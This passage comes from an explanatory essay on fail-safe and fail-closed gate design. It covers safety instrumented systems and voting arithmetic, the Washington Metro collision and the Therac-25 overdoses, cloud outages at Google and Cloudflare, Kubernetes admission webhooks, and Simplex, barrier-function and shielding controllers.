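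Such a system has the same parts as the shop's refund gate. *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand (2018) from the Norwegian university NTNU, divides it into sensors, a "logic solver" that decides whether to act, and final elements such as valves. The logic solver is the decision point and the valve is the enforcement point. Unlike a refund, the flow needs permission at every moment, so any interruption withdraws that permission.

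The right resting position for a valve depends on the process. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the example of a heat exchanger that must not overheat. When the air fails, the valve should close if it supplies steam and open if it supplies refrigerant.

The sensor, like the valve, should fail safely. Suppose its signal rises with the temperature. If a fault makes the signal fade, the controller treats the process as too cold and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm never sounds. An extra alarm for a missing signal catches only a sudden loss. LANL recommends a sensor whose signal falls as the temperature rises, so that a lost signal looks like overheating and the controller turns the heat down. The first design has the same weakness as the Cedar rule that stopped forbidding connections when a fact was missing.

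Another common precaution is to represent the lowest valid reading with a current of 4 milliamps and the highest with 20. A cut wire carries no current, which is outside the valid range, so the logic solver can detect the fault.

Some safety functions can't work this way because they need energy to act. If a motor has to open a valve to relieve pressure, a power cut leaves the valve shut. Designers then need backup power and more frequent tests, and they have to include the power supply in their reliability calculations. Sometimes they choose this design deliberately. An airbag that inflated whenever a wire broke would cause crashes, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't be switched off safely.

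### Safe and dangerous failures

Under the international standard IEC 61508, a safe failure is one that causes a needless shutdown or makes one more likely. Such a failure is the industrial equivalent of a spurious refusal. A dangerous failure prevents a shutdown when one is needed. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook extract, says that many engineers dislike the term "safe failure" because a needless shutdown can be expensive.

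A needless shutdown can also be unsafe. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that stopping and restarting a plant stresses its components, and that hazardous events are more likely during start-up. Repeated false alarms also make people lose confidence in the safety system. Some needless actions are dangerous in themselves, such as closing the outlet valve of a vessel that is still filling.

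People notice a needless shutdown at once, but a valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until somebody tests it or it has to close. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on the same asymmetry when they argued for default deny.

Experience reveals dangerous failures too slowly. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand consider a component with a rate of two hidden dangerous failures per million hours. If the owner tests it once a year, it will take about 56 years on average for a test to find a failure. An owner with one such component learns almost nothing from a decade of clean tests, but a plant with 25 of them can expect to find a failure roughly every two years.

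### The arithmetic of voting

Designers can reduce either kind of failure by adding channels that each detect the danger independently and signal for a shutdown. They then choose how many channels must signal before the plant shuts down. One is enough in a one-out-of-two design, while a two-out-of-two design requires both.

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures in one channel and τ the time between tests. If λτ is small, the probability that the channel has failed by time t after its last test is about λt. This probability rises from zero to about λτ between tests, so the average chance that a single channel fails when needed is about λτ/2.

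A one-out-of-two design fails only if both channels have failed. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. Multiplying the two channels' average probabilities would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both probabilities are highest at the same time, just before the next test. A two-out-of-two design fails if either channel has failed, with probability of about 2λt, which averages λτ. A two-out-of-three design fails if any of its three pairs of channels has failed, so its average is about three times that of one-out-of-two.

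For needless shutdowns, let s be the rate at which one channel calls for a shutdown without cause, and r the time it takes to repair such a channel. The formulas in the NTNU slides then give these results for independent failures:

| Design | Average chance of failing when needed | Rate of needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | λτ/2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)²/3 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | λτ | 2s²r |
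| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² | 6s²r |

Now suppose each channel has one dangerous failure per million hours and the owner tests it yearly. Then λτ = 0.000001 × 8,760 = 0.00876. Suppose also that each channel sends a needless shutdown signal once per 100,000 hours on average, and that a repair takes 24 hours.

| Design | Fails when needed | Average time between needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 0.0044 | 11 years |
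| One-out-of-two | 0.000026 | 6 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0088 | 24,000 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000077 | 7,900 years |

If the plant needs a shutdown once every ten years, the single channel would fail to provide it about once in 2,300 years. Adding a second channel makes that failure about 170 times rarer if either channel can act, but doubles needless shutdowns. If both channels have to agree, needless shutdowns almost disappear, but the system is twice as likely to fail when needed. Two-out-of-three voting performs well on both measures but needs a third channel.

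These results are too optimistic because they assume that channels fail independently. A bad batch of parts, a blocked pipe or a technician's mistake can disable several channels at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy.

The simplest correction assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures affects all the channels together. These shared failures act like one extra component that can disable the whole system, with an average chance of failure of βλτ/2. If β is 5%, that is

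0.05 × 0.00876 / 2 ≈ 0.00022

The remaining 95% of failures are still independent, so the one-out-of-two total is

(0.95 × 0.00876)² / 3 + 0.00022 ≈ 0.00024

The same 5% share can be applied to needless shutdowns:

| Design | Fails when needed | Average time between needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 0.0044 | 11 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00024 | 6 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0085 | 226 years |
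| Two-out-of-three | 0.00029 | 223 years |

Shared failures now account for about 90% of the one-out-of-two total and 76% of the two-out-of-three total. The second channel makes failure only 18 times rarer, not 170 times. Adding a third channel able to act alone would reduce the one-out-of-two total only from 0.00024 to 0.00022, because a shared failure would disable the third channel too. The owner would do better to test twice as often, which halves the shared part, or to use channels that have less in common.

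The share can differ between the two kinds of failure. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a stuck valve actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

Repairs can matter even more than shared failures. Suppose that fixing a failed channel in the one-out-of-two design takes a month. If the owner disconnects both channels during the repair and keeps the plant running, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that this adds about 0.0015 to the average chance of failure, which is 57 times the 0.000026 that the design achieves in theory. Stopping the plant during the repair would avoid this increase but halt production for a month.

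### Locks on nuclear weapons

Most plants can tolerate an occasional needless shutdown, but for nuclear weapons, governments treat both failure to detonate when ordered and unauthorised detonation as unacceptable. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise.

The best-known gate for this purpose is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without the code. According to doc.surf's *permissive action link*, Sandia National Laboratories showed Congress a prototype in 1961, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. The device was originally called a "proscribed action link", but military leaders changed the name because "proscribed" suggested that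 officers were forbidden to use their weapons.

Suppose a designer puts two independent locks in series, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening without authorisation and a one-in-1,000 chance of staying shut when it should open. An unauthorised person has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both, but an authorised user is blocked about once in 500 attempts. Adding locks therefore helps meet the "never" requirement, that the system never opens without authorisation, but makes it harder to meet the "always" requirement, that it opens whenever an authorised user needs it to. As with the channels in a plant, a fault shared by both locks would make unauthorised access more likely than one in a million.

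In Schneider's terms, "never without authorisation" is a safety property that a gate can enforce. No lock can guarantee "always with authorisation", because that also requires a working weapon, a message that gets through and people who act on it. The US military therefore estimates the probability that an authorised launch will succeed. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction that defines part of this reliability as the chance that crews receive a valid order and take every action needed to carry it out.

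Even the "never" half depends on more than the lock. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and combines design features of the weapon with security, operating procedures and safety rules. A lock might only delay a thief, so guards have to be able to recover the weapon before the thief defeats the lock.

### A fail-safe railway that failed dangerously

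The Washington Metro used de-energise-to-trip circuits to keep its trains apart. Equipment at one end of each section of track sent a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When the signal arrived, the receiver energised a relay (an electrically operated switch), which marked the section as vacant. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the relay dropped and marked the section as occupied. A power cut or a broken connection would also make the relay drop, and other trains would stop.

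On 22 June 2009, a train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes the cause. A faulty transmitter produced an unwanted oscillation, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks without passing through the rails. The oscillation was close enough to the real signal to energise the relay, so the control system treated the section of track as vacant while a train stood on it.

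The fail-safe default put the first train in more danger. The system sent speed commands only to trains it could detect, and a train that received no command had to stop, so the undetected train stopped inside the faulty section. The system then sent the train behind it a command to accelerate to 55 miles per hour. The second train's operator applied the emergency brake, but the stationary train had come into view too late.

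Railway engineers call a failure in the unsafe direction a wrong-side failure. This one had lasted five days. On 17 June technicians had replaced a component and then raised the transmitter's power to make the circuit work, which also made the false signal strong enough to energise the relay. Almost every train after that disappeared from the system as it crossed the section, but had enough momentum to roll out the other side. The train that was hit had entered at only about 25 miles per hour, because its operator was driving manually in heavy traffic.

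A gate that stored earlier readings could have detected this, because a train that disappears from one section without appearing in another is still on the railway. The system calculated speeds from the current readings alone. A separate display did raise alarms about faulty sections, but it produced about 8,000 a week across the network, and they cleared without anyone having to respond. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

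The Metro had also developed a test that would have found the fault, after two near-collisions in 2005 that involved the same kind of failure, but none of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about it. De-energise-to-trip protects against faults that remove energy but not against faults that supply energy in the right form, so designers have to look for those separately and keep testing for them.

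### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The gate in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was part of the same software as the operation it controlled, whereas the Metro's gate was separate from the trains but misread a signal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the definitive account. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted an earlier model, the Therac-20, with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but it left out some of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses.

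The machine had a turntable that moved different equipment into the path of the beam. One position held a mirror, which staff used with a light to line up the patient. The beam was not supposed to come on in that position, but in January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, it did:

1. While the operator prepared the treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. On each pass it added one to a counter. Any value other than zero meant that the turntable's position needed checking.
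2. Another routine read the counter. If the value was not zero, it checked the position and raised a fault flag if the position was wrong. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.
3. The counter occupied one byte, which can't hold a number above 255. On every 256th pass it therefore returned to zero.
4. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly such a moment. The software skipped the check, found no fault flag and turned on the beam with the mirror still in its path.

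The patient should have received 86 rads in total but may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL repaired this bug by having the set-up routine store a fixed non-zero number instead of counting.

The turntable check had the wrong default, because the beam could come on unless a fault flag blocked it. Skipping the check therefore had the same effect as passing it. A de-energise-to-trip design would have required a continuous signal that the turntable was in the right place. If the check didn't run, there would have been no signal and the beam would have stayed off.

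Mistakes in the surrounding code could also disable the gate. The set-up routine and the safety check shared memory, so an ordinary counting error in the set-up routine switched off the check. Anderson had required a checking mechanism to be tamper proof and always invoked, mainly with attackers in mind. This one failed both requirements without an attacker. A permission check that runs inside an agent's own program has the same weakness, because a bug anywhere in that program may change the check's data or skip its code.

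Another Therac-25 bug allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the Therac-20 had it too. Two Therac-25 patients in Tyler, Texas, died after an operator edited the treatment settings quickly and the software left the machine in an inconsistent state. At the University of Chicago, where students practised on a Therac-20, a physicist had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started. Leveson and Turner explain that the students' unusual editing was triggering the bug, but the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off.

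Those circuits also hid the bug, and nobody had traced the blown fuses to the software. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the new machine, which lacked that protection. A good gate can make faulty software look reliable, so the gate's owner should investigate unexplained refusals and not treat a lack of accidents as a reason to remove the gate.

AECL's safety analysis could not have revealed the problem because it left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Yet it assigned a probability of 0.00000000001 to the computer selecting the wrong energy. The voting calculations above are useful for comparing designs, but they can mislead in the same way because they cover only the failures that someone thought to include.

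After the Yakima accident, US regulators refused to rely on another software repair. The final plan added a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse and improved the checks on the turntable's position. With this independent protection, safety no longer depended on finding every dangerous software error, which the regulators could not be sure they had done.

However, a physical device is not necessarily independent. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. To find out whether an interlock is independent, an owner has to trace what can switch it off.

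### Guards that workers defeat

The machine at Tyler often stopped for no serious reason, so the operator had grown used to pressing one key to continue. When it paused during the first overdose there, the display showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed the key, and the machine fired again.

In factories, people often go further and disable the gate, for example by removing a guard or bypassing its switch so that the machine runs with the guard open. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020–2022 German survey of 839 people, most of them workplace safety specialists. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and the rest temporarily. In wood and metal processing, the estimated total was 39.6%.

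These estimates come from people who chose to answer a survey advertised partly on social media, so they could be much too high or much too low. But older research also found a high rate. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that they found around 37% of protective devices were defeated at least some of the time, including many on newer machines. The two surveys measured different things, so the lower recent figure doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, although 57% of the recent respondents believed it had.

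If the guard is permanently out of action on one machine in ten, the average chance that a guard will fail when needed is at least 0.1, more than 20 times the 0.0044 calculated for a single working channel. A factory in this position would probably reduce risk more by restoring its defeated guards than by spending money on a second channel.

Workers defeat guards mainly because the guards obstruct work. Asked which tasks were most often involved, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52% setting up and adjusting the machine, and 51% repairs. In all of these tasks, a worker may need to watch the machine move from close by, which is impossible if the guard stops all movement. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Administrators respond to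 a similar pressure when they give an account broad permissions to stop its requests from being refused.

Just over half of the respondents had seen a case where a superior knew that a guard had been defeated. Guards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. A quarter of respondents knew of an accident that had resulted from the practice, and EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

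Stricter enforcement would probably help, and 49% of respondents wanted tougher action from management. But workers still need a way to clear jams, and DGUV points to machines that lack a safe operating mode for such tasks. If the manufacturer provides one, workers can do the job without defeating the guard, and the guard is still in place when normal production resumes.

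## When the gate breaks, or when refusing is dangerous

A gate that fails closed interferes with legitimate work. Whether that is acceptable depends on the request.

Let p be the probability that a request the gate cannot decide is harmful, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusing is cheaper on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). Here is the rule applied to some invented figures:

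| Undecided request | p | H | C | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of $10,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $20 | $100 | $19.80 | Refuse |
| Quota check on one call to a cloud service | 5% | $0.01 | $1 | $0.0005 | $0.95 | Allow |
| Refund of $200, random fault | 1% | $200 | $5 | $2 | $4.95 | Allow |
| Refund of $200, fault caused by an attacker | 50% | $200 | $5 | $100 | $2.50 | Refuse |

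Rough estimates are enough for the first two rows. Refusing the transfer is right if at least about one in 500 such requests is harmful, and allowing the cloud call is right unless about 99% of calls are over quota. The refund is a closer decision because the right choice changes when p reaches 2.4%.

If a company sent all of these requests through one gate with a single setting for faults, failing closed would break customers' applications to save a fraction of a cent, and failing open would lose an average of $100 on every undecided transfer. The company should therefore choose a setting for each kind of action.

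The last two rows describe the same refund. When the decision point fails at random, the usual mix of requests arrives during the outage. An attacker who can crash it will do that first and then send fraudulent refund requests, so p has to be the share of harmful requests during an outage, which may be far higher than on a normal day. Failing closed also lets this attacker stop everyone's refunds by crashing the decision point.

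The harm from a refusal is also hard to estimate from normal days. One failed cloud call may cost a dollar, but a broken gate refuses every call at once, including the calls customers need to notice and respond to the problem. A gate can often hold a request instead of refusing it for good, though, and C is much smaller if the transfer can wait an hour.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

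Every request to Google's cloud services must pass a gate that checks, among other things, that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. The gate's core program, Service Control, crashed around the world on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google customer, copied Google's incident report in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault had been in place for two weeks. On 29 May Google added extra quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region, watching for problems. None appeared, because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. The code had no error handling for bad data and no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn the checks on gradually, starting with its own projects.

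At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy change with unintended blank fields to the database tables that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the record to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

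Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had built the feature with a "red button" that turned off that part of the code. The button was ready about 25 minutes after the incident began and had been applied everywhere by the 40-minute mark. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Google had to limit the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and the us-central-1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

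The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Ventrata reported trouble with its web checkout and payment processing.

The refusals in this outage were a side effect of the crash, since the code had no instruction for a blank field. Google has since promised to divide Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. The expected-cost rule supports this for quotas, where a few hours of excess use would have cost Google far less than a worldwide outage. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and Google does not specify which checks will fail open. A request to read another customer's database is much more like the $10,000 transfer. Separate modules would at least let Google treat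 quota and authorisation checks differently.

Google also promised to spread such data in stages, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants every region to have the same data almost instantly. Staged release conflicts with fast revocation because it delays withdrawing a permission as much as it delays the spread of a mistake. One compromise is to send out revocations of individual grants immediately, in a format the software already handles thousands of times a day, and to release everything else gradually. The June outage required both untried code and a kind of record that this code had never read.

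### The Kubernetes failure policy

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of computers, lets the owner choose what happens when a gate breaks. Before it creates or changes anything, its API server (the component that receives all requests) can send the request to an admission webhook, a separate service that may approve, reject or edit it. If the webhook returns an error or doesn't answer in time, a setting called `failurePolicy` determines whether the server rejects the request ("Fail") or lets it continue ("Ignore"). According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the default is "Fail", and the server waits 10 seconds unless the owner sets another limit between 1 and 30.

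An example in the same guide splits the choice by action. It registers a webhook twice, once for most requests with "Ignore" and once for changes to access rights with "Fail". If the webhook goes down, staff can keep deploying programs but can't grant anyone new access rights. As an emergency override, the example also lets specially authorised users skip the check on access rights.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting webhooks that edit requests fail open and having a separate check examine the final result. Suppose a webhook adds a security setting to new programs that lack it. When the webhook is down, requests that already include the setting go through, and the later check rejects the others. Only that check has to fail closed, and it can be simpler because the API server can evaluate many rules itself, without contacting another service that might fail.

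Add-ons don't always keep Kubernetes' default. One add-on, KEDA, adjusts how many copies of a program a cluster runs. Its checks use "Ignore" unless the owner changes them, according to *Admission Webhooks* in the KEDA 2.14 documentation. An owner who knows only Kubernetes' default would expect the opposite.

Kubernetes counts requests rejected because of webhook errors separately from requests the webhook denied. Other gates would benefit from the same separation, because without it an operator can't tell a surge of refusals caused by gate errors from a surge of forbidden requests, and may respond to the wrong problem.

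### Carrying on with the last valid policy

A gate that cannot get a usable new policy may still have an old one. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for many websites, calls continuing to use the old one "fail stale". It adopted this approach after an outage on 18 November 2025 that resembled Google's. Cloudflare (2025) explains that one of its filters scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot, using a file regenerated every five minutes. A database change added duplicate entries to the file, pushing it past its limit of 200 entries. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it read the file, and people trying to reach customers' sites got error pages.

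The older version kept running, but it gave every visitor a score of zero. Sites that blocked bots would then have turned away many genuine visitors. Software can therefore keep running after a fault and still refuse nearly everyone, if it replaces a missing fact with a value that the policy treats as suspicious.

Cloudflare reports that under the new procedure, the software would reject the unreadable file and keep using the previous one. If it had no previous file, the bot filter would fail open. Cloudflare has decided whether each of its other critical products should fail open or closed by asking whether reduced protection is better than no service.

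Kubernetes has a similar rule for policies that the API server loads from files on disk, an early test feature introduced in version 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026). When an owner changes a file, the server validates the new version before applying it. If the new version is invalid, the server keeps the old policy and logs the error. At startup the server has no old policy to keep, so it refuses to start if any file is invalid. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used decision point, can keep an old policy for startup. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes an option to save the latest active policy to disk, so that OPA can start from the saved copy when it can't reach the server that distributes policies.

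The drawback is that the gate keeps enforcing rules its owner has tried to replace. Suppose the shop learns that customers have been manipulating its refund agent. An employee lowers the limit from $500 to $50 but makes a typing error in the file. The gate rejects the file and keeps allowing refunds just under $500, while the shop believes the new limit is in force. The list of common problems in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* includes policies that do not take effect because a reload failed. The server records each failure in a log and a counter, but somebody has to check them.

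An old policy therefore needs a maximum age, just as a revocation list does, and that limit should depend on the action. Using a day-old list of bot characteristics may do little harm, but using a day-old list of people allowed to make payments could do a lot. Once the policy passes its maximum age, the gate must again either fail open or fail closed.

Microsoft documents a compromise for outages of Entra, its sign-in service. A backup service renews access for people who already have a session. It refuses new sessions, but more than 90% of sign-ins to Entra are renewals. The backup can't look up some facts in real time, such as a user's role, group or risk level, so by default it uses the facts recorded when the session began. An administrator can turn off this default for a particular policy, and the backup then denies access whenever it can't evaluate one of that policy's conditions.

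Suppose a policy requires a second login step from anyone with an administrator role. Alice starts a session as an ordinary user and becomes an administrator an hour later, just before an outage. The backup still treats Alice as an ordinary user and doesn't require the second step. Turning off the default would close this gap, but the backup can't check who has the role, so it would have to lock out every user of the applications that the policy covers.

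The maximum age of the facts depends on the age of the session, and Virtualization Review (2026) reports that sessions from the last three days should keep working. But Microsoft's backup service receives the same revocation events as the main one, so a user whose access Microsoft has revoked through those events cannot get back in during an outage. Accepting stale roles while keeping revocations current seems sensible, because revocations are few and tend to matter most.

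### Gates that block their own repair

When a gate fails closed, it may also block the actions needed to fix it. Kubernetes' developers describe a webhook that runs inside the cluster it protects and rejects any new program without a certain label. The webhook's own program lacks that label, so if the computer running it becomes unhealthy and Kubernetes tries to start a new copy elsewhere, the webhook rejects the copy. Two webhooks that check each other's programs can also get stuck if both go down together, since neither can start without the other's approval.

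The usual fix is to exempt the webhook's own part of the cluster from its checks. This leaves that part unguarded, so the developers also recommend restricting who can change anything there. Kubernetes also doesn't let ordinary webhooks check changes to the settings that control webhooks, because a faulty one could otherwise block its own removal. As a result, anyone with enough privileges can delete the cluster's gates. The policies loaded from disk can forbid such deletions. If one of these policies is faulty, the owner can edit its file directly on the server, where the policy has no effect.

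Cloudflare had the same trouble on a larger scale. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company admits that its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during outages in November and December. Customers without an active session also could not log in to change their settings during the November outage, because Cloudflare's login page uses one of the company's own products to tell people from bots, and that product was down.

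Cloudflare has since built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026. These drills matter because a path used only in emergencies can stop working without anyone noticing. A backup path is also a second route to the protected systems, so it needs its own gate that doesn't depend on the broken one.

People who can't work during an outage may also find their own ways around the gate. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask after the November outage, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new connections "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo these changes. An owner who counts only the refusals will underestimate the harm from failing closed, since some of the refused work will go ahead without any gate.

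### When stopping is not a safe state

All these choices rest on the assumption that a refusal leaves the world as it was. A blocked payment can go out later, but de-energise-to-trip, where losing power triggers a shutdown, doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, because a gate that can only stop things can't keep it flying. Such systems need a gate that can take a safer action than refusing.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the Simplex design, explained it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has three parts:

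- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified
- a checker, which decides at every step which of the two controls the machine

The checker passes the complex controller's command only if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. This check doesn't require evaluating whether the command is good or how the complex controller generated it.

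Take a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead. The simple controller brakes as hard as it can, which slows the car by b = 5 metres per second every second. From speed v, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, or 10 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second. The checker runs every half second, and the complex controller asks to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second:

| Distance to obstacle now | Distance after half a second | Speed by then | Distance needed to stop | Checker's choice |
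|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 14.75 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | Pass the command |
| 17 m | 11.75 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | Brake |

At 17 metres the car can still stop with 7 metres to spare. But if the checker passed the command and ran again half a second later, the car could no longer stop in time. The gate therefore has to act while recovery is still possible, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

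The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the checker, so engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the whole analysis. This resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Sha gives a similar example in the Boeing 777, whose flight control system has a sophisticated main controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747.

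The checker in the car example would give a rough ride. After half a second of full braking from 17 metres, the car is 12.6 metres from the obstacle and moving at 7.5 metres per second. The request to accelerate is recoverable again, so the checker passes it, then brakes again soon afterwards. A designer can reduce this switching by requiring a larger margin before the complex controller takes over again.

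### Barrier functions

A barrier function limits commands gradually. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that measures how much safety margin remains, so that the machine is safe whenever h(x) ≥ 0. The gate then allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it may do so, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the condition holds at every moment, the margin after time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so a machine that starts safe stays safe. Aaron Ames and colleagues survey the method in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (2019).

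For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle. The margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If u is the acceleration that the controller requests, d shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/b

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the most acceleration that the gate will allow:

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With b = 5, v = 10 and γ = 0.5, the gate treats a request for an acceleration of 2 as follows:

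| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 | Accelerates at 2, as requested |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 | Brakes at half strength |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 | Brakes at full strength |

The gate replaces a forbidden request with the nearest one it can allow. In this example, an allowed command always exists, because full braking keeps the margin constant and so satisfies the condition. Designers have to prove that this holds for each barrier function. Without that proof, the machine could reach a state that counts as safe but where every available command breaks the condition.

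The value of γ determines how early the gate intervenes. At this speed and with γ = 0.5, it starts to limit the request when the obstacle is 38 metres away. With γ = 2, it would start at 17 metres and brake much more sharply. Both settings are safe in theory. The lower one gives more time to absorb errors but interferes more with ordinary driving.

### Shields for learned controllers

Some machines make choices that are easier to describe as separate steps than as smooth motion. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues developed a gate for these in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it will try harmful actions unless something prevents it. A shield is a gate that software computes in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment:

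1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. Mark any other state as unsafe if, whatever the agent does there, the environment could respond in a way that leads to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to an unsafe one.

A simplified version of the paper's water tank example shows why step 2 is necessary. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for three seconds. If the agent opens it at 95 litres and nobody draws any water, the tank could reach 101 litres and overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres. A gate that looked only one second ahead would allow it at 95 litres, because the level could reach only 97 in that time.

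A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second arrangement, the designer must decide whether to penalise the agent for replaced choices. Without a penalty, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so removing the shield after training would be dangerous. Similarly, the Therac-20's protective circuits hid a software bug.

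### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind all three methods apply to a model of the machine and its surroundings. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 10 metres from the obstacle, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop if the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The gate follows its rule and orders full braking. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second. If the road is dry but the brakes take half a second to respond, it hits at 7.1 metres per second.

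Designers can protect against this by assuming the worst. If the model uses the wet-road figure, the gate leaves 16.7 metres for stopping from the same speed, and it will often slow the car unnecessarily on dry roads. Designers can also allow for delays and measurement errors. A shield's model must include everything the environment might do. If the valve can sometimes add 3 litres a second, a shield computed for 2 litres will let the tank overflow.

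A larger allowance doesn't help with an event the model leaves out. If another car pulls in 5 metres ahead, the margin is negative before the gate can act, and even full braking can't restore it in time. The guarantee holds only if the machine starts with a safe margin and the environment behaves as the model allows.

The model also defines what counts as safe. In the braking example, a stationary car always counts as safe. Stopping keeps the car from hitting the obstacle ahead, but traffic behind may hit it, or a train may if it stops on a level crossing.

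### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these confirmations as a precaution when its service was young. For one car at one broken light, the expected-cost rule supports them, because waiting a few seconds does little harm and driving into a junction at the wrong moment could kill someone.

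On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities regulator, its cars detected dark traffic lights as early as noon and had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' confirmation requests to remote workers began to rise far above normal, and the workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

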